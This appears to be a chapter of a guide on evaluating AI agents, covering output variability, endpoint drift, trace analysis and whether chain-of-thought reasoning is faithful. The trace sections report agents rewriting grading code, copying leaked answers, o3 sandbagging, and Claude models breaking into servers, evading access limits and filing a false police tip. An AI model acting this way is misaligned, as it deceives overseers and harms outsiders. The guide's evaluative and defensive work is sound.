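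### Why identical requests get different answers

A fixed model on a fixed endpoint can still give different answers to the same request. Some of this variation is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and at temperatures above zero the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable but often doesn't.

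The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In a common 16-bit format, (2048 + 1) + 1 comes to 2048, because the format can't store 2049 and rounds it down, but 2048 + (1 + 1) comes to 2050. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch size the largest source of the variation. The retailer's agent may therefore answer an attack differently when the server is busy.

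Such tiny differences matter mainly when the choice of token is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. But the model generates each token based on the ones before it, so one changed token can lead to a completely different answer.

Evaluators who control the hardware can avoid much of this. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open-weight models classify sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. They used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware at temperature zero, the labels never varied. For five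 of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so choosing a single host would not have solved the problem.

### Changes to a live endpoint

Drift, a change in a model's behaviour over time, became a common worry in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that these versions were openly different, so the comparison does not show whether supposedly fixed versions change.

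To check whether the models behind APIs change over time, researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes. Hosts that mainly serve open-weight models had about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, Azure and xAI together, and OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none. No provider confirmed a change, and some of the shifts may reflect new hardware or software with little effect on behaviour.

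In a later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. They used prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model shows in the output. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company announced that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. An evaluator who missed the announcement could have reported the new model's results under the old name.

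Faults can change a model's behaviour too. Chauvin and Lalanne's team reports that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. A dated model name would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the infrastructure.

### A drift check with 200 prompts

This kind of monitoring shows that something has changed, but not whether the agent still refuses forbidden refunds. To check that, the vendor can rerun part of its own test. Suppose the agent passed 180 of 200 fixed prompts in August and passes 171 of them in September, with the same harness, settings and grader. Twelve prompts have gone from pass to fail, and three from fail to pass.

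Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test for such comparisons. It uses only the 15 prompts whose result changed. If the agent is as good as before, each of these is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is

p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2^15 ≈ 0.035.

The numbers in brackets count the ways 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 15 prompts could have gone from fail to pass, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. The decline is therefore significant at the usual 5% level. Treating 180 and 171 as results from two unrelated sets of prompts would give a p of about 0.17, which is not significant.

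The vendor should also have run the 200 prompts twice on the same day in August, to see how many results change when the agent presumably hasn't. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the only change was switching on a cache, which lets the server reuse earlier calculations. This changed the text of 34–47% of answers to maths problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the problems went from wrong to right and a similar share from right to wrong, so overall accuracy hardly moved. At that rate, the results for about 12 of the vendor's 200 prompts would change without any change to the weights.

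If the two August runs differ on a dozen prompts, 15 changes by September are unremarkable, and only the uneven split between the two directions of change suggests a decline. If they differ on only two, 15 changes suggest that something is different even if the split is 8 to 7, a pattern McNemar's test would not detect.

The same-day rerun also guards against a biased baseline. If the vendor published the best of several August runs, or kept only prompts that the agent had passed, an unchanged agent would tend to do worse on the next run. The coin-toss assumption would then be wrong, but the second August run would show a similar decline, and the vendor could use that run as the baseline instead.

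A check of this size detects only fairly large changes. With 15 changed results, a split of 11 to 4 gives a p-value of 0.12, so the net loss must reach nine prompts, or 4.5 percentage points, to be significant. Passing the check therefore does not confirm that attackers still achieve at most 2% of their goals. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of one, 12 independent monthly checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 46% of years. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this with a statistical method that accumulates evidence from one check to the next.

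### The settings to report

Pape and colleagues recommend that evaluators of a hosted model report the provider, the exact model name, the date, all settings and any version code in the responses. If a router forwards the requests, they should also record which host answered each one. The table adds the other settings that affect a robustness result, with invented entries for the retailer's agent.

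| Field | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Exact name, with a hash if the weights are public, and whether it is the released version | Snapshot of 3 August 2026, as released |
| Provider | Company and endpoint | The model developer's own API |
| Access dates | First and last request | 10–14 August 2026 |
| Precision and engine | Bits per weight, inference engine and version | Provider does not disclose them; version code saved with each response |
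| Sampling settings | Temperature, any other limits on random choice, maximum length | Temperature 1.0, no other limits, 8,000 tokens |
| Reasoning effort | Level or token budget | Medium |
| System prompt | Full text, by commit | Retailer's prompt, commit 7c41e0a |
| Safeguards | Every filter, and whether it was on | Developer's default filters and vendor's injection filter, both on |

Evaluators should write "not disclosed" where a provider keeps something secret, because a blank could also mean that they forgot to ask. They should write out the value of any default setting, since the provider may change the default later. They should also state whether safeguards were on, because a result with safeguards off describes the model itself rather than what an attacker will face.

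### When a change calls for a new test

A robustness result applies only to the version tested. When the vendor changes something, it can't assume that the 1.8% attack success rate still holds, but not every change justifies repeating all the tests. The table suggests which changes do, though this is partly a matter of judgement.

| Change | Suggested retest |
|---|---|
| New snapshot or any further training | Full |
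| Safeguard removed, replaced or retuned | Full |
| New role or policy in the system prompt | Full |
| Different host, inference engine or precision | Partial |
| Different reasoning effort or sampling settings | Partial |
| No known change | Regular drift check |

A full retest includes the fixed attacks, a new adaptive test and ordinary customer requests. The adaptive test has to be new because the evaluators designed the old attacks for the old version. A change to the system prompt requires a full retest because, as Park and colleagues found, even a change of personality can make an attack far more successful.

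For a partial retest, the vendor could rerun the fixed attacks and ordinary requests, plus a random sample of the adaptive goals. If attacks succeed significantly more often than before, it should run a full retest. A partial retest seems reasonable after a change of host or engine, which usually has a small effect but occasionally a large one, as with Ollama.

Providers may object that they cannot keep every old snapshot available for comparison. Each one takes up expensive hardware even if few people use it, and some have weaknesses that make the provider want to retire them. But customers often stay with old versions. In late 2025, Li and colleagues still saw requests for Qwen2.5-72B on the services they monitored, despite later Qwen releases.

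Under this rule, a result no longer applies once the version it describes is retired, but permanent access to that version is not required. Providers can make this manageable by announcing retirement dates early enough for evaluators to run the old and new snapshots on the same test. They could also store the weights of retired models and run them again if an accident or dispute requires it. Evaluators can keep copies of open weights, and for closed models they can at least keep the responses.

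Retiring a model causes the most trouble when its old name still works but leads to a different model. A host has good reason to redirect requests for the old snapshot, because returning an error would stop the retailer's customer service until someone fixed it. But after a redirect, the retailer would be running an agent that nobody had tested, perhaps without knowing it. A host that redirects requests should therefore name the new model in every response.

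## Keeping full traces and reading them

Once a host retires a model, the traces (full records) of earlier test runs may be the only evidence of how it behaved. Traces matter for current models too, because a results file contains little more than verdicts. The vendor's file might list 491 of 500 refund attacks as blocked, but it doesn't show whether the agent ignored the hidden instruction, never opened the product listing that contained it, or tried to pay the refund and failed because the refund tool crashed. Someone has to read the traces to find out.

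### What a trace must hold

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a trace into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. During execution, the model repeatedly writes some reasoning, calls a tool and receives a result or an error message, until it finishes or reaches a limit. The outputs are the final answer and its grading. The last column of the table describes an invented run.

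| Part | What to keep | Example for one refund attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions, system prompts, tool descriptions, limits, starting data | The retailer's prompt, the customer's first message, and the order database with the altered product listing |
| Execution | Every model response, with any reasoning the provider returns; every tool call, with its result or error; changes to the environment | The agent reads the listing at step 4, requests the forbidden refund at step 6 and gets a time-out error |
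| Outputs | Why the run stopped, the final answer or state, and the grader's input, rules and verdict | The agent stops at step 9, the database shows no refund, and the grader records a blocked attack |

In this run, the agent followed the hidden instruction, and the attack failed only because the refund tool timed out. The grader's verdict is correct under the vendor's definition of success, but it is poor evidence that the agent will resist the same attack when the tool works.

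A model's inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider each supply some of them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a conflict between instructions in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models therefore wrote an explanation instead of leaving the answer blank. This lowered their scores, and someone who saw only the benchmark's prompt would blame the models.

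### What pass or fail hides

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 runs for about $40,000. They then searched 1,634 traces from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find traces matching a written description. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent had found the benchmark's answers online, in a public copy of the dataset or in a research paper. Agents also look up answers in coding tests. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the human programmer's fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

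Agents have also changed the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases of this documented by the testing organisation METR. The results file for such a run looks the same as one for a genuine success.

Broken tools can lower an agent's score. In about 40% of the failed tasks that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure, because agents often recover from errors. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment that provides better evidence. Researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing some missing Python packages.

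A refusal can look like an inability to do the task. According to Mohl and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 traces and found that one model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks. The model submitted its refusals through the tool meant for answers, so a grader that checks only for correctness would count each one as a failed attempt.

An agent can do harm whether or not it completes its task. Some agents in the leaderboard runs booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. Harmful steps can also help an agent succeed. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool.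 The model found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used it to run commands there, and completed its calculations. Checking only the calculations would not have revealed how the model completed them.

### Four principles and an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues call the systematic study of traces log analysis, and propose four principles for it.

1. **Decide what to check.** An evaluator may want to know whether the score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability would carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. To learn whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases are enough. People can quickly dismiss false alarms about something so rare, so the search should aim to miss as little as possible. Estimating how a behaviour relates to success requires keeping both misses and false alarms low.
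2. **Confirm that the traces contain what the question requires.** Nobody can decide whether an agent cheated without seeing the instructions it received.
3. **Write a rubric and test it.** A rubric is a set of written rules for deciding whether a trace shows the behaviour. The evaluator refines it on some traces, then compares its labels with people's labels on others.
4. **Relate the labels to the results.** If agents cheat almost exclusively in runs they fail anyway, cheating has barely inflated the score. The evaluator can also calculate a risk ratio, the probability of success with a behaviour divided by the probability without it.

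On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed in runs where they corrected one of their own errors. Correcting errors probably helps, but a risk ratio can't establish that, because easier tasks may make both correction and success more likely.

Kirgis and colleagues applied the principles to τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent must follow an airline's written policy while helping a customer simulated by a language model. Their results covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To develop a rubric, they looked at tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the traces, and checked every task by hand.

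A review of 50 airline tasks found faults in 25. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Another eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

The study's measure of success is the probability that an agent completes the same task five times out of five. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

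C(c, 5) / C(n, 5),

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs from n. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs scores 56/252, or about 22%. Averaged over the 13 models, the score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones.

Since each group has 25 tasks, the overall average of 20.8% and the sound tasks' average of 40.0% imply that the faulty tasks averaged 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%. Agents almost never completed the faulty tasks five times out of five, as we would expect if most were close to impossible. But the researchers began their search where agents failed, so they may have noticed faults more readily in hard tasks than in easy ones. Their rubric for the model readers also covered only failed runs, so faults that let a wrong answer pass may remain among the 25 "sound" tasks.

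Even without the faulty tasks, the score does not measure robustness. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, such as a refund or an upgrade. Kirgis and colleagues used a model to find the conversations in which the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar five-out-of-five scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The scores don't show this difference because an improper refund and a forgotten bag both count equally as failures. With only 13 tasks, the fourfold difference is a rough estimate, but a retailer choosing between the two models could not have seen it from their success scores.

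### When a low score overstates safety

A score that is too low makes an agent look less useful than it is if the test is of customer service, but safer than it is if the test is of dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Suppose a model solves 14 of 100 hacking tasks and refuses 30. Its recorded success rate is 14%, but it solved 20% of the 70 tasks it attempted. If someone found a way around its refusals, it might solve anywhere from 14 to 44 of the 100. The report should therefore count refusals separately from failed attempts.

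Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests by Apollo Research, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that scoring very well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer some incorrectly. Written reasoning may not reveal a model's real motives, but without the trace, evaluators would have had little reason to ask about them.

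Other causes have nothing to do with the model's choices. A scoring bug in HCAST, a benchmark on which METR reports results, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Limits on the length of a run can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents' results on simulated cyberattacks kept improving as their budget rose to 50 million tokens. If traces show that many runs ended at the limit while the agent was still making progress, the score is a poor guide to what an attacker with more money could achieve.

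Attack tests on the retailer's agent have the same problem, because an attack succeeds only if the agent can carry out the harmful action. A faulty refund tool lowers the agent's score on ordinary requests and makes it look more robust. If a high share of attacks fail and unusually many ordinary requests fail too, that is a reason to check the traces for broken tools.

In tests of whether an agent behaves safely, however, a low score understates safety. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, when the agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

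Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents about the test. Telling them it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its purpose shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. An agent that mistakes a warning for a test of its persistence might continue where it would otherwise stop. An evaluator with only the scores could not have distinguished this misunderstanding from a willingness to ignore warnings.

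### What automated scanners find and miss

Mohl and colleagues note that some evaluations use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task, which is too much for people to read in full. They built scanners, which are language models with a rubric, to search traces for four kinds of benchmark fault. They ran each scanner with GPT-5.4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the results with human labels on coding, research, hacking and customer service benchmarks. The table gives the estimated share of faulty traces that each scanner flagged. The last column gives the share of flags, from either model, that people judged correct.

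| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either model | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could find the answer without doing the task | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
| The task doesn't specify the form of the answer | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
| A tool or the environment failed | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |

The scanners did find real faults. Some CORE-Bench tasks involve identifying what a line in a chart represents, and the answer is written in the code that draws the chart. In one run, GPT-5.4 considered skipping the slow calculations and took the label from the code. In another task, the answer is the colour of a line, and the grader accepts "blue" but rejects "light blue".

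But even with both models, the scanners missed a quarter of the cases in which the answer was available, and about six in seven of their flags for tool failure were wrong. Many errors came from a lack of context. CORE-Bench leaves software uninstalled because installing it is part of the task, yet the GPT-5.4 scanner often reported the missing software as a tool failure. In a customer-service test, it flagged a simulated customer's mention of an order number as a leaked answer.

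The detection rates are uncertain. Human reviewers confirmed only ten tool failures in the sample, so the 95% interval around GPT-5.4's 74% detection rate runs from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while they labelled the test traces, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also disagreed with each other about some cases. A scanner built for a single benchmark could do better, because the researchers tried to cover many kinds of fault and did little to optimise any one scanner.

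A scanner can only find what appears in the trace. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave models access to the correct solution, the models often did the task without using it, and sometimes failed. Those traces contained little sign of the flaw in the test. A different model might use the solution every time, so finding no problems in one model's traces doesn't show that the benchmark is sound for others.

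### How many traces to read

An evaluator who reads a sample of traces and finds no faults can calculate how common faults might still be. Let p be the share of traces with a fault, and s the probability that the reader notices a fault when there is one. Each trace then has a probability of p × s of producing a confirmed fault, and the chance of finding none in n independent traces is

(1 − ps)^n.

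To rule out a fault rate of p at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps).

Mohl and colleagues set p at 5%. For a human reader who notices 80% of faults, ps is 0.04, and the formula gives 74 traces. For a scanner that detects 50%, ps is 0.025, and the formula gives 119. They round these to about 75 and 120. The shortcut for clean results from the attack tests also works here, except that the upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3/(n × s) instead of 3/n.

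Some of the scanners fell far short of 50%. GPT-5.4 achieved 25% for unclear answer formats, and at that rate the evaluator needs about 240 traces. Sonnet 4.6 achieved 17% for tool failures, which requires about 350. The calculation assumes that a person checks every flag and excludes false alarms. As in the attack tests, the traces must be independent, so ten attempts at the same refund should count as one.

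For the retailer's agent, the vendor could take a random 120 of the 491 goals recorded as blocked and run a scanner on their traces to find runs in which a tool failed or the attack text never reached the agent. If the scanner detects half of such runs and a person confirms none of those it flags, fewer than 5% of the blocked goals, or about 25, are likely to be invalid. Excluding them would raise the measured attack success rate from 1.8% (9/500) to at most 1.9% (9/475). The vendor should also read the traces of all nine successful attacks, because they show how the defence fails and one person can read them in a day.

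If the sample contains faults, about 200 traces are enough to estimate how common they are to within 5 percentage points, provided the fault rate is below 10%. Measuring a scanner's detection rate takes much more work. Mohl and colleagues recommend using about 100 confirmed faults, which means reading about 1,000 traces by hand if one in ten has a fault.

### Traces that nobody had read

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had the model invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a police page about the case, it filled in a form as someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" near the scene. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or buy anything,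 but did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had stored a transcript of the run, but this didn't help the police until somebody read it. Anthropic has since used the transcript to argue that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

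The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A pass-or-fail grade is especially likely to miss this behaviour, because the workaround may be what lets the model finish the task.

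Evidence of the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests also went unread, some of it for about three months. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its traces only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. The review of 141,006 runs started on 23 July, and Anthropic found suspicious traces and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents it found in that review dated from April. The search later grew to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

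Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks runs as they happen. If a model aggressively tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Live checks are the right approach for any test that could affect outsiders, since reading the trace afterwards can't undo the harm. For a test inside a sealed copy of the retailer's store, reading a sample of the traces before publishing the result is enough. In both cases, the report should state how many traces were read, when, and whether a person or a model read them.

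### Objections to log analysis

The order database is a good way to decide whether an attack succeeded, because the retailer loses no money if no forbidden refund goes out, whatever the agent was doing at the time. But the retailer also wants to know what will happen next month, which the outcome alone may not predict. An attack that failed because of a time-out may succeed once someone fixes the tool. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about success through a shortcut, which may disappear after a small change to the scaffold or the environment. They also cite METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests, so a pass is an imperfect guide even to the outcome people care about.

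A related objection is that a well-built test needs no log analysis. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. In the leaderboard runs, for example, an agent from the official τ-Bench repository had worked examples in its prompt, some of which were actual test items. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only through log analysis, after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results.

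A more serious objection is that model graders bring back the same errors. If a language model can misjudge whether an attack succeeded, it can also misjudge whether a tool failed, and checking it with a third model only postpones the problem. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one stated behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than carrying out the task. Their results support this only in part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 faulty airline tasks but also flagged nine sound ones, and GPT-5 found 23 and flagged 12 sound ones. People disagree too, as a team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand and reached a different verdict on nine of them.

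Model graders are therefore useful for deciding which traces a person should read, but the share of traces they flag is not the fault rate. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged about 11% of traces that had no tool failure. To estimate the fault rate, an evaluator needs human labels and the same correction for grader error that applies to attack success rates.

Having a model read the traces adds only modestly to the cost of an evaluation. The leaderboard's 21,730 runs used about 2.5 billion tokens in model calls. At the price Kapoor and colleagues list for GPT-5, $1.25 per million input tokens, having a model read all of them once would cost about $3,100, or 8% of what the runs cost. Several rounds of refining a rubric would multiply that figure, but an evaluator can refine it on a small sample. The human checks are probably the larger expense.

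### Sharing traces without leaking them

Developers have good reasons not to publish traces. A trace contains the test item and often a correct solution, so publishing it can leak the test. Traces may also contain customers' details, or prompts and tools that the vendor considers trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

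Removing too much from a trace makes it useless for log analysis. Mohl and colleagues describe an automated auditor, BenchGuard, that found 83.3% of the known faults in one science benchmark without traces and 91.7% with full ones. On another benchmark, where only trace summaries were available, adding them gave no consistent benefit. A summary also depends on what its writer thought important, so it is poorly suited to finding problems that nobody expected.

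Evaluators can avoid much of the privacy problem by filling the test store with invented customers. If they have to use real conversations, they should replace each name, address and card number with a consistent label, such as "customer 12", so that a reader can still see that a refund for customer 12 went to customer 31. They should mark every deletion and keep a complete copy, protected from later changes, in case a dispute depends on something they removed.

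Different readers also need different amounts of detail. For the retailer's agent, the vendor might divide access as follows.

| Reader | Material |
|---|---|
| Public | The rubric, the number of traces read, counts of each fault, and a few traces from test items no longer in use |
| Buyers and independent evaluators, under a confidentiality agreement | All traces with personal data replaced, including prompts, tool errors and grading |
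| A few named reviewers, on the vendor's own computers | Complete traces, including current private test items |

Independent evaluators should choose which traces they read, either at random or with their own scanner, because a vendor that picks the sample can leave out the embarrassing ones. To do this, they need a list of every run, including runs that crashed or that the vendor repeated.

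## What a model's written reasoning can prove

An evaluator can check the actions in a trace against the environment. For example, if the trace shows a refund at step 6, the order database should show it too. Many traces also contain the agent's explanation of its actions, taken from the model's chain of thought (the text it generates while working towards an answer). The evaluator can't use the database to confirm that the explanation gives the real reasons for those actions.

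Suppose the agent reads a product listing with a hidden instruction to refund $200, writes that it should ignore instructions from sellers, and issues no refund. If it refused for that reason, it should also ignore differently worded instructions from sellers, but it may follow them if it was only reacting to a familiar phrase.

### The hint experiment

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes that a model's internal mechanisms are hard to interpret, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in its behaviour instead. The most common method is to plant a hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) provides a simple example, based on online posts whose authors ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 100 posts whose authors were, in most readers' view, clearly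 in the wrong. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Ask the model whether the author is in the wrong.
2. Ask again, with an added sentence stating that an expert thinks the author is not in the wrong.
3. If the answer changes from yes to no, check whether the reasoning mentions the expert.

The prompts differ only in the expert's opinion, so that opinion probably caused the change in the answer. If the reasoning discusses only the author's conduct, it has left out something that affected the answer. A model can also change its answer by chance, so the experiment needs many questions or repeated runs.

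In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also examined models that had learned through reinforcement learning to use hints more often to earn rewards, and these models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

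Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depends on who or what judges the reasoning. When Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 responses, their results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A published rate for another model is therefore a poor guide to the retailer's agent. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the responses acknowledged the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6% did so in the final answer, so an evaluator who saves only final answers will miss most acknowledgements.

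*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint experiment treats incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a large network. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that the hint test had flagged was faithful by other measures. This is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive. But if the reasoning omits that the agent's refusal depends on a particular phrase, it can mislead an evaluator as badly as a false reason can.

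### Tasks that require reasoning

The hints in these experiments are easy to use, so a model that reads "the answer is A" can choose A without writing anything about it. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), researchers instead gave each model maths problems it had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer then meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue.

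Some clues were too complicated to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. This standard is looser than the hint experiment's, and the models did not reliably meet a stricter one that required them to acknowledge the clue. The unnatural prompt METR used to make the models rely on the clues may also have encouraged them to mention the clues more often.

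Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 recent models. They gave the models simple and complicated hints that pointed to wrong answers. One complicated hint gives the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder after division by 4 is 2, and the hint points to C. They measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points for simple hints but was at most 5 for complicated ones. The models may have been open about complicated hints, or they may have followed them less often.

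Small influences can go unmentioned even when the task does require reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had models diagnose thyroid disease from a list of patient details. They removed one detail at a time and sampled up to 2,000 responses to each version. If the model gives the correct diagnosis with probability p₁ when the detail is present and p₀ when it is absent, the share of correct answers that depended on the detail is at least

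(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

With p₁ = 50% and p₀ = 40%, for example, the share is at least 20%. In cases where Qwen3-8B almost never gave the right diagnosis without written reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers on average, but the reasoning almost never presented the patient's sex as a factor. The largest model tested has 31 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the strongest current models.

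These findings are compatible if written reasoning reveals complicated plans better than it reveals small influences. An agent that splits a large refund into smaller ones to stay under a limit would probably plan this in its reasoning. But its reasoning might show no sign of a friendly tone that tipped a close decision in a customer's favour.

### When the provider returns only a summary

Evaluators can't read the raw reasoning of many leading models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary, which a different model writes, but newer Claude models leave it out by default. The response also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which evaluators can store but not read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with summaries only on request.

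A summary of a model's reasoning makes a missing reason harder to interpret, because either the model or the summariser may have left it out. In Dhoot and Hao's tests, GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of unacknowledged hints, at 38 points. OpenAI doesn't release that model's raw reasoning, so the summariser may have left out some acknowledgements that the model made.

If a vendor uses summaries of its agent's reasoning to argue that the agent recognises attacks, the report should say that they are summaries, who or what produced them, and with what settings. OpenAI also returns the number of reasoning tokens, so an evaluator can report how much reasoning a summary covers. A finding of "no suspicious reasoning" is weak evidence if it rests on a 200-word summary of 20,000 tokens.

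Providers can give independent evaluators more access than ordinary customers get. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models.

### When the model suspects a test

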